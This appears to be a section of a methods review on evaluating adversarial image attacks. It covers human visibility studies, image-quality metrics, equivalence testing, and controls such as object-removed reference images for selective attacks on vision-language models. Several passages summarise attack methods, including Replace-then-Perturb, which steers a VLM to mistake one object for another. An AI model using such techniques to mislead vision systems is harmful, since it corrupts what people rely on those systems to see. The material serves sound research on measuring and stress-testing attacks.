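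Viewers don't always rate identical images as a perfect match. In *Security of Facial Forensics Models Against Adversarial Attacks* (2019), participants who compared a clean image with itself rated the match 4.49 out of 5 on average.

### An early test of SSIM on adversarial noise

Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues collected side-by-side ratings to find out which metrics match human judgment (*Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, 2019). Three of the four researchers later worked on VIP.

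Researchers cropped 12 ImageNet photographs and attacked each one with six methods (FGSM, BIM, PGD, MIM, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner) at five strengths, producing 360 adversarial images. All six methods add noise computed from a classifier's gradient. Eighteen people rated the images from 1 ("very annoying") to 5 ("imperceptible") in a controlled viewing room, with the original always on the left.

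The table compares the average ratings with 15 quality metrics and three simple pixel measures. Pearson correlation, computed here after fitting a curve, measures how closely a metric predicts the ratings. Spearman correlation measures only how well the metric ranks the images. A value of 1 is perfect for both.

| Metric | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| Most apparent distortion (MAD) | 0.977 | 0.973 |
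| PSNR | 0.962 | 0.958 |
| Noise quality measure | 0.942 | 0.936 |
| Weighted signal-to-noise ratio | 0.941 | 0.936 |
| SSIM | 0.936 | 0.939 |
| Visual information fidelity (VIF) | 0.925 | 0.932 |
| Visual signal-to-noise ratio | 0.923 | 0.917 |
| Information fidelity criterion | 0.922 | 0.914 |
| L2 (overall pixel distance) | 0.914 | 0.958 |
| VIF, pixel version | 0.913 | 0.925 |
| Universal quality index | 0.901 | 0.907 |
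| Feature similarity, colour version | 0.900 | 0.944 |
| Feature similarity | 0.891 | 0.943 |
| L0 (number of changed pixels) | 0.885 | 0.915 |
| Visual saliency-based index | 0.876 | 0.955 |
| Multi-scale SSIM | 0.858 | 0.942 |
| Gradient similarity | 0.835 | 0.954 |
| L∞ (largest change to any pixel) | 0.517 | 0.645 |

Among the 15 quality metrics, SSIM ranked fifth by Pearson correlation and eighth by Spearman. It did worse than PSNR, the kind of simple pixel comparison it was designed to improve on. L∞, the quantity that a perturbation budget limits, ranked last. Its value is the same whether an attack changes one pixel or every pixel by 8 levels.

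In the results from Fezza and colleagues, L2 had a Spearman score of 0.958, and only MAD scored higher. PSNR had the same score as L2 because both depend only on the mean squared error when all images are the same size, so they put the images in the same order. Fezza and colleagues conclude that quality metrics should replace the pixel measures, but these results don't support that conclusion for L2.

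These results come from older research. All the attacks targeted one classifier, Inception v3, and the study didn't include LPIPS. The researchers also chose attack strengths that covered the whole scale from invisible to very annoying. Almost any measure that rises with the amount of noise can separate a faint pattern from a ruined picture. It is harder to distinguish between two mild attacks, which a paper on selective attacks usually has to do.

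### LPIPS and perceived change

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, tested LPIPS on a wider range of attacks, including some that shift pixels or change colours. Participants saw one image for a second, a blank screen for a quarter of a second, and the other image for a second, then said whether the two were the same. The researchers collected about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs. Participants called identical pairs different 4.1% of the time.

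LPIPS computed with AlexNet, without the fitted channel weights, had a correlation of 0.94 with the share of "different" answers. This correlation was calculated over 21 averages, one for each of seven attacks at each of three strengths. LPIPS can therefore rank attacks by how visible they are on average, but an individual image could still have a low LPIPS and an obvious flaw.

Liu and colleagues also compared each attack's average metric scores with how often participants flagged its images. The table gives the absolute values of the Spearman correlations. The correlation for SSIM is negative because SSIM falls as changes become more visible.

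| Test | SSIM, all attacks | LPIPS, all attacks | SSIM, noise attacks only | LPIPS, noise attacks only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beside the original | 0.77 | 0.78 | not reported | not reported |
| Alone, after clean examples | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Alone, no examples | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.75 |

Both metrics predict side-by-side judgments better than judgments of single images, as expected, since the metrics compare an image with its original. They also predict better when every attack adds the same kind of change. For noise attacks judged after clean examples, the correlation between L∞ and detection was only 0.05. Most of those attacks had the same budget of 8/255, so the budget could hardly explain why people noticed some more than others.

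### Why finding no difference is not enough

An ordinary significance test checks whether the data contradict the assumption that people rate clean and adversarial images the same. A small study may find no significant difference only because it has too few ratings.

*An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) concludes that changes of up to 4/255 are visually indistinguishable in practice, because participants in a task with three choices were right 35% of the time and guessing would give 33%. But a score this close to chance doesn't establish that people couldn't see the changes. If the 35% came from 100 answers, for example, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 44%, which would mean people noticed the change in about one image in six and guessed on the rest.

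An equivalence test reverses the starting assumption. The researcher chooses a margin, the largest difference that is too small to matter, then assumes that the true difference is at least that large. The usual procedure, two one-sided tests (TOST), checks separately whether the data rule out a difference above the upper limit and one below the lower limit. At the usual 5% level, both tests pass when the whole 90% confidence interval lies within the margin.

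The table shows invented results with a margin of 0.2 rating points. The standard error measures how much the observed gap would vary by chance if the researcher repeated the study.

| Observed gap | Standard error | Ordinary test | 90% interval | Equivalence test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.25 | No significant difference | −0.11 to 0.71 | Equivalence not shown |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | No significant difference | −0.03 to 0.13 | Equivalent |
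| 0.12 | 0.03 | Significant difference | 0.07 to 0.17 | Equivalent |

The first study found no significant difference, but it can't rule out a gap of 0.7 points. The third found a real difference that is too small to matter by the chosen standard.

Careless participants can also make an attack look invisible. Liu and colleagues tried Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and found that workers called about half of all pairs different, whether the images were identical or had nothing in common. With enough random answers like these, an equivalence test would succeed for any attack, so a study needs trick questions to identify participants who aren't looking.

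### Six attacks that people could detect

In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) applied equivalence testing to six attacks without pixel budgets. Three of the attacks recolour the image, and three alter it with diffusion models, a type of image generator. The 346 participants passed checks of colour vision, comprehension and attention. Each rated 50 clean and 50 adversarial images, shown one at a time, from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real), giving 34,600 ratings in total.

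The equivalence margin was 0.2 points in either direction. The researchers based it on how much the average rating of clean images varied between random groups of 50 participants, so it is weak evidence of how large a difference viewers would care about.

| Attack | Type | Clean images | Adversarial images | Gap | Adversarial images flagged by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | Diffusion | 0.6 | −0.5 | 1.1 | 29% |
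| ACA | Diffusion | 0.7 | −1.2 | 1.9 | 61% |
| SemanticAdv | Recolouring | 0.9 | −1.1 | 2.0 | 89% |
| DiffAttack | Diffusion | 1.0 | −1.4 | 2.4 | 89% |
| cAdv | Recolouring | 0.9 | −1.7 | 2.6 | 90% |
| NCF | Recolouring | 1.0 | −1.7 | 2.7 | 95% |

None of the six attacks passed the equivalence test. Failing it doesn't prove that people can see the changes, but even the smallest gap is more than five times the margin of 0.2. The p-values for the upper limit all round to 1.000, so a test of the opposite claim, that the gap is larger than 0.2, would be highly significant for every attack.

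The attacks may have needed unusually strong changes, because Fazlija and colleagues used a classifier trained to resist small ones. Participants' ratings of clean images depended on what else they saw. Those who rated AdvPP images gave clean images 0.6 on average, compared with 1.0 in the NCF group, a difference of twice the margin. Comparing adversarial ratings between studies can therefore be misleading unless the clean ratings are reported too.

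The researchers also asked GPT-4o to rate the images, which cost about $5 for roughly 3,000 images, compared with £215 for a study with people. GPT-4o rated most images from four of the attacks negatively and 96% of clean images positively, but it missed most of the AdvPP images and over a third of the ACA images. Newer models may do better. For now, the result supports using a model to reject obviously visible attacks before paying for human ratings, but not to confirm that an attack is invisible.

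### Metrics applied to individual images

Fazlija and colleagues compared 15 metrics, including SSIM and LPIPS, with people's ratings of individual adversarial images, one attack at a time. The highest correlation was 0.46, for a neural-network metric called TOPIQ on SemanticAdv images. SSIM had the lowest correlation on the same images, at 0.07. For each of the other five attacks, the best metric reached only 0.10 to 0.27, so LPIPS did no better than that.

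These figures are far below the 0.94 from Laidlaw and colleagues, but the two studies measured different things. Averaging over many images cancels out the errors a metric makes on each one. Comparing images from a single attack removes the large differences between attacks that make ranking easy. The SCOOTER participants also never saw the originals that the metrics used.

Some of the low correlations may come from having few ratings for each image. NCF's 3,050 ratings covered 1,839 images, fewer than two ratings each, so chance had a large effect on the averages. But AdvPP images had about ten ratings each, and the best metric's correlation was still only 0.10.

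SSIM and LPIPS are therefore more useful for comparing how visible similar attacks are on average than for deciding whether a particular image is acceptable. This weakens the case for applying a threshold to single images, as Brachemi Meftah and colleagues did with an SSIM of 0.7.

### From visible changes to preserved content

Most of these studies look at attacks on classifiers. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) includes two human studies of attacks on VLMs. In one, participants labelled 25 clean and 25 adversarial images as clean or perturbed. They identified 42% of the adversarial images as perturbed when the perturbation budget was 16/255, and 27.4% when it was 8/255. At the smaller budget, they also made more mistakes on clean images.

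In the other study, participants saw 40 adversarial images, 10 from each of four attacks, and had to pick the 20 that looked most perturbed. They picked 84% of the images from one attack, 54% from another and about 30% from each of the remaining two. These percentages show how the attacks compare with each other but not how noticeable the changes were, because participants had to pick half the images, so the average would be 50% even if no changes were visible.

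A viewer might notice speckle across the street scene and still recognize both cars and the traffic light, so noticing a change doesn't mean that content was lost. An image can also look real after its content has changed. Fazlija and colleagues describe ACA's outputs as new images that only vaguely resemble the originals, yet ACA had the second-smallest gap in their study. To test whether the background is visibly preserved, researchers could ask participants to name or count the non-target objects in each version.

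None of these ratings shows whether a model still interprets the background correctly. People would have to rate the model's captions to show that. The preservation scores for VIP and for BCR, the attack by Guesmi and Shafique, are computed automatically. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues looked at some of the answers for VIP themselves, but considered it impractical to inspect every result.

Having people rate a sample would be affordable, however. If three people each rated 200 pairs of captions at 30 seconds a pair, they would need 5 hours in total. At the £9 an hour that SCOOTER paid, that would cost £45 before fees and checks.

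Human raters would need careful instructions. *Boosting the Local Invariance for Better Adversarial Transferability* (2025) contains a 1-to-10 rubric for captions of attacked images that ranks objects first and background last. A caption with the right main objects and actions can still get 8 or 9 despite background errors. For a selective attack, raters, like model judges, should ignore the target object and mark everything else in the clean caption as kept, changed or missing.

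## Baselines and controls that make a score readable

Suppose a paper reports an average caption similarity of 0.50 between clean and adversarial images. If the target objects fill most of each photograph, an attack that hid them perfectly and preserved the background could produce that score. If each target is one pedestrian on a busy street, the attack probably removed much of the background content too. If captions of unrelated photographs average 0.45 with the same sentence encoder, the attack may have preserved almost none of the original content.

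To interpret the score of 0.50, a reader needs the scores for perfect concealment, a harmless change and total loss of background content, measured on the same images with the same VLM, prompt and sentence encoder.

### Harmless changes and total loss

The simplest control is to caption the clean image again, which shows how much random decoding alone changes the captions. If the two captions have an average similarity of 0.90, an attack that scores 0.88 has barely changed the description. With greedy decoding, the score is always 1. The "No Attack" row in Guesmi and Shafique's results has a similarity of 1.00 for every model, so it doesn't show how sensitive the captions are to trivial changes. To measure this sensitivity, researchers who use greedy decoding could save the clean image as a high-quality JPEG before captioning it again.

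Random noise of equal size shows how much of the damage any disturbance of that strength would have caused. The noise has to match the attack's actual changes, not just its perturbation budget, because an attack may use only part of its budget or concentrate its changes on the target region. One way to match them is to shuffle the attack's own changes among the pixels, separately inside and outside the target region. This keeps their size and rough location but destroys their pattern. If the shuffled noise lowers caption similarity to 0.70 and the attack scores 0.65, most of the drop may have little to do with the attack's design. The model's answers about the target need the same check, since heavy noise can also hide an object. This control matters most for attacks with a large budget or, like VIP, no budget limit.

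Comparing an image with an unrelated one gives the score to expect when none of the original content is preserved. As with image embeddings, the score for captions is rarely 0, since captions often share stock phrases such as "The image shows". Researchers can run this control for captions without new model runs by comparing each clean caption with that of another photograph in the test set.

### Covering the target

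Covering the target region with a plain box removes all of the target's pixels, but it isn't equivalent to perfect concealment because the VLM also interprets the box. Guesmi and Shafique show a scene of chickens near a fence in which masking or blurring the target made the model report dogs or cows.

On ImageNet photographs, the masked images had a caption similarity of 0.46 on Instruct-BLIP, compared with 0.65 for VIP and 0.87 for BCR. Since both attacks scored higher than masking, masking doesn't represent perfect concealment. It is more useful as a minimum standard, because a selective attack should do less damage than a box over the object. VIP didn't meet this standard for caption similarity on COCO, where it scored 0.52, 0.55 and 0.57 on the three models and masking scored 0.54, 0.56 and 0.59, although VIP retained slightly more objects.

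Masking can't show whether BCR's 0.87 is good. The target is often the photograph's main subject, so a caption that left it out might score well below 0.87. BCR's captions may describe the background very well, or they may replace the target with something similar, like the sea urchin in the underwater scene. A reference with the object removed could help distinguish these two cases.

### Comparing with an image that lacks the object

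An object-removed reference is the original photograph with only the target removed. The attacked VLM captions it with the usual prompt, and researchers compare the adversarial image's caption with this caption instead of the clean image's caption. Perfect concealment should then score about as high as two captions of the same image. In the earlier two-part example of image features, perfect concealment would score 1 instead of 0.447, and destroying the background would score 0 instead of 0.894.

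The reference is for judging the model's output. SSIM and LPIPS should still compare the adversarial image with the clean one, because the two should look the same to people.

Research on tools that erase objects from photos shows how much the choice of reference matters. In *Object Remover Performance Evaluation Methods using Class-wise Object Removal Images*, Oh, Shim and colleagues (2024) used a driving simulator to capture the same street scenes with and without cars. They erased the cars with LaMa, an inpainting model that fills in missing parts of a picture, using six masks that ranged from a tight outline of the car to one with a wide margin around it.

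With the original images as the reference, the tightest mask scored best on every metric, including SSIM and LPIPS. It changed the fewest pixels and left traces of the cars, so its output was closer to the original. With the true car-free images as the reference, a slightly wider mask scored better on SSIM and LPIPS. In a separate test on COCO photographs of people, 23 participants cast 230 votes for the best removal. The same wider mask got 134 votes and the tightest got 9.

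*ClickRemoval* (Zhang and Zhuang, 2026) calls the original image an unsuitable reference for object removal and uses edited images without the target as references for about 5,000 test samples. Comparing a selective attack's captions only with the clean captions creates the same problem, because traces of the target raise the score.

### How Replace-then-Perturb builds a reference

*Replace-then-Perturb* (Jang, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) builds reference images for a related attack that makes a VLM mistake one object for another. The segmentation model CLIPSeg finds the object from a text prompt such as "stop sign" and marks its pixels. An inpainting model then replaces those pixels according to a second prompt, such as "50 mph sign". The attack changes the original photograph until its patch embeddings resemble those of the edited version. For a reference image without the object, the inpainting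 model would fill the marked area with background instead.

The researchers wrote 1,001 questions about 100 images. The answers to 499 should change with the object, and the answers to the other 502 should stay the same. For the first group, an attack succeeds if the model's answer is at least as similar to the answer for the edited image as to the answer for the clean one.

This rule compares each answer with two references, but it doesn't define a score for total loss of the background content. An answer unrelated to either reference could fall on either side, so an attack that wrecked the image might score around 0.5. With one sentence encoder and a majority vote over reference answers from five VLMs, the full method scored 0.635 on LLaVA 1.5 at a budget of 16/255. An older attack, which pulls the image's embedding towards the new object's name, scored 0.431. The paper's tables don't include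 random noise or an unrelated image, so it is hard to tell how far 0.635 is above the score that damage alone would produce.

The rule doesn't work for the 502 background questions, because both reference answers should be the same. Jang and colleagues instead ranked three attacks by how closely the resulting answers matched the expected ones. The average ranks were 1.24, 1.29 and 1.35. Without ties, the ranks 1, 2 and 3 would average 2, so the attacks must have tied often. The researchers describe the similarities as nearly identical but report only the ranks and a rating derived from comparing the attacks, so readers can't work out how many background answers each attack preserved.

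The edited image is both the attack's target and the reference for scoring the attack. If the inpainting model repaints a pencil next to the apple, the attack is optimized to reproduce that mistake, and doing so improves the score. Daw and colleagues avoided this in the caption-based version of HiPS by writing two target-free captions for each image, one for the attack and one for scoring. Researchers could likewise make two reference images with different inpainting models.

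### Errors that inpainting adds

Inpainting can invent objects. *ERASCORE* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows eight methods trying to erase a pickleball paddle from a table. One method filled the gap with copies of a ball from elsewhere on the table, and another produced a malformed ball. If a reference caption mentioned the extra balls, a perfect attack would lose points for leaving them out.

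Traces of the target cause the opposite problem. If they make the VLM mention the target in the reference caption, failed attacks score too high. Moon, Nam and colleagues (2024), in *BEAF*, had to deal with such traces when they made 1,727 edited versions of 500 COCO photographs to test whether VLMs notice missing objects. They outlined each object automatically, widened the outline and filled the area with LaMa. People then sorted the results and repaired those with leftover shadows or fragments, because even a small part, such as a cat's tail, can reveal the removed object.

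Editing can also change the rest of the picture. *EraseLoRA* (2025) reports substantial colour differences outside the target area in some before-and-after pairs. Pasting the original pixels back outside the mask fixes this for edited images. Photographing the scene twice with a fixed camera, as *OmniEraser* (2025) did for its benchmark, avoids invented content, but it isn't possible for existing collections such as ImageNet and COCO.

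Even a real photograph without the object shows only one of many plausible backgrounds. Lee and colleagues compared object-removal results with such photographs for 506 samples, then checked whether the metrics ranked the results as people did. The average rank correlation was 0.16 for SSIM, 0.13 for LPIPS with VGG and 0.32 for LPIPS with AlexNet. DreamSim had the highest correlation of the 16 metrics that used the photographs, at 0.54. These results are another reason to compare captions or object lists from the result with those from the reference, since they depend much less on the exact texture of the filled area.

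People should check at least a sample of the references. Automatic quality scores can't replace this human check, because *PROVE* (2026) found that metrics without a reference image tend to give higher scores to blurred results.

A checked reference can also provide a baseline for questions about objects. If a VLM reports a pedestrian in 5% of street scenes from which the pedestrian has really been removed, an attack that leaves the rate at 6% hides the pedestrian almost as well as removal does. Questions about the background need a baseline too. Moon and colleagues measure how often a model's answers about other objects change when one object disappears, and report that they change often. Researchers should subtract that rate from the damage they attribute to an attack.

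### Two attacks with the same similarity to the clean image

The numbers in this table are invented. They are average caption similarities for one VLM on one set of photographs.

| Image | Similarity to the clean caption | Similarity to the object-removed caption |
|---|---|---|
| Clean image, captioned again | 0.95 | 0.52 |
| Clean image with shuffled noise | 0.93 | 0.52 |
| Target region masked | 0.46 | 0.60 |
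| Object-removed reference, captioned again | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Attack A | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| Attack B | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Unrelated image | 0.12 | 0.14 |

Attacks A and B do equally well on similarity to the clean caption, but only A comes close to a perfect attack on both measures. A perfect attack would score about 0.52 on similarity to the clean caption and 0.95 on similarity to the ideal caption. Attack B's captions are less similar to the ideal than the clean captions are (0.45 against 0.52), so by this measure the attack did worse than no attack. Its effect also goes beyond that of noise, since noise alone scores 0.93 on similarity to the clean caption.

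An attack can score high in the right-hand column without removing the target. If the clean caption names ten objects, removing one hardly changes the caption, so an attack that does nothing might score 0.90 against the reference. Researchers therefore also need to report how often the attack removed the target.

### How dropping failures can reverse a ranking

The VIP study averaged caption similarity only over successful attacks, which can reverse a ranking. In another invented example, attacks C and D each alter the same 100 images, half of them easy and half hard, and are scored by similarity to the object-removed caption.

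| | Attack C | Attack D |
|---|---|---|
| 50 easy images | 0.80, all targets hidden | 0.75, all targets hidden |
| 50 hard images | 0.50, all targets hidden | 0.40, no targets hidden |
| Average over successes only | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Average over all images | 0.65 | 0.575 |
| Average over images where both succeeded | 0.80 | 0.75 |

Attack C is better than D on both kinds of image, but D has the higher average when each attack's failures are left out, because C's average then includes 50 hard images that D's omits. The other two averages both rank C first. The average over all images ranks C first here because a failed attack scores low against the object-removed caption. Against the clean caption, D's failures would score close to 1 and raise its average.

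Comparing metrics only on images they can all score is good practice even when nothing has failed. Lee and colleagues' new metric had a correlation of 0.674 with human rankings on all 808 samples, but DreamSim could score only 506 because it needs a photograph without the object. On those 506, the new metric's correlation was 0.646 and DreamSim's was 0.536. Comparing DreamSim's result with the 0.674 from all 808 samples would have exaggerated the gap.

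Control images can also help explain missing scores. In Jiang and colleagues' main experiment with the rival attack NatADiff, 191 of 600 image pairs had no preservation score because SAM3 couldn't find the subject in one or both images. The researchers had generated a matching image for each pair with the attack switched off, and SAM3 also found no subject in that image for 157 of the 191 pairs. In the other 34 pairs, SAM3 failed to find the subject only in the attacked image. Without these controls, a reader might have blamed the attack for all 191 missing scores.

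### Target size and uncertainty

An average over all target sizes can conceal that one attack works better on street scenes and another on close-ups. Hiding a hen that fills 80% of a photograph is a different task from hiding one that fills 5%, because the large hen leaves little background to preserve and a large hole for the inpainting model to fill. Papers could report separate results for targets that cover, say, less than 10% of the image, 10% to 40%, and more than 40%.

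Researchers should also give an interval for each average. A common method is the bootstrap, in which they draw images at random from the test set, with repeats allowed, until the new set is as large as the original, and then recalculate the average. They repeat this thousands of times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages. To compare two attacks, they calculate the difference between the attacks' scores on each image and apply the bootstrap to those differences.

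The two HiPS variants succeeded on 47 and 45 of 50 images (94% and 90%). The 95% confidence intervals are about 84% to 98% and 79% to 96%, so the study can't show which variant is better.

When each image has several questions, the bootstrap should resample whole images. Jang and colleagues' 499 questions come from 100 images, and questions about the same image are likely to succeed or fail together. Treating them as 499 independent results would make the confidence interval too narrow.

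### Evaluators that the attack didn't use

Jiang and colleagues computed their attacks on one classifier, ResNet-50, and tested them on five others. The version without a carrier object put the target class among ResNet-50's top five guesses for 98% of images, but the average for the other classifiers was 2.2%. Damage to the background could be just as specific to one model. A paper that claims the background is preserved for models other than the attacked one therefore needs to test a captioner that played no part in the attack and report that captioner's own removal rate.

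Researchers who use an independent image encoder should still compare its features for the adversarial image with its features for the clean image, because the object is still in the adversarial image.

The object-removed caption, however, should come from the attacked VLM. A different model would describe the same scene in different words, and the sentence encoder would count some of that difference as damage. In Jang and colleagues' results with the same sentence encoder as before, their full method scored 0.647 when the reference answers came from LLaVA 1.5, the attacked model, and between 0.508 and 0.583 when they came from any of the other four models. Differences in wording probably explain part of that gap, but the changes may also have suited LLaVA 1.5's answers better.

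### What image editing already does

Like PIE-Bench, *Omni IIE Bench* (2026) scores the background separately from the edited area. *Agent Banana* (2026) also checks the attributes of each non-target object, which is close to asking a VLM about each object after an attack.

Weak methods can also get high preservation scores in image editing. In a test on 20 images, *SatEdit* (2026) found that the editor Nano Banana 2 changed the surroundings least and had the best preservation scores, but also changed the target region less than SatEdit did. *One Evaluation Is Enough* includes a combined score that weights the success of the edit by how much background is retained. For a selective attack, multiplying the removal rate by the retention rate would give a score of 0 to an attack that does nothing. But 90% removal with 60% retention would score the same as 60% removal with 90% retention, so a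 paper should report both rates along with the combined score.

An attack study should mark the target region on the clean image and keep it fixed. *Agent Banana*, an image-editing paper, instead defines the background for its SSIM and LPIPS scores as the pixels that changed by less than a certain threshold. Attack studies should not copy this method, because badly damaged background pixels can drop out of the score. *Efficient and Faithful High-Resolution Image Editing with Sparse Cross-Resolution Denoising* (2026) starts from a fixed mask and, for SSIM, also leaves out the strip along the mask's edge.

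A mask can separate the target from the background in pixels and, roughly, in patch embeddings, but not in a caption. Scoring a caption separately means giving one score for the target and another for everything else, with the second measured against a caption of the image with the object removed.

### Which controls to run first

Making five extra images for every test photograph usually takes less computation than the attack itself. VIP takes up to 1,500 steps per image, and each step requires a gradient. In Zhang and Zhuang's tests, LaMa erased an object in 0.82 seconds on a consumer graphics card, so 1,000 references would take about 14 minutes, plus the time to mark the targets and caption the results. At 10 seconds each, a person could check 200 of them in just over half an hour.

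The object-removed reference removes the most ambiguity because it shows what a perfect attack would score. If inpainting isn't reliable enough, researchers can delete the target from the clean caption by hand, but the edited caption won't include anything else the VLM would have mentioned in its place. The next most useful controls are the similarity between unrelated captions and a comparison on shared images, with intervals, neither of which needs new images or captions.

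The shuffled-noise control is worth adding for attacks with large perturbation budgets, and a repeated caption is essential only when decoding is random. Masking adds the least of these controls if a good object-removed reference is already available.
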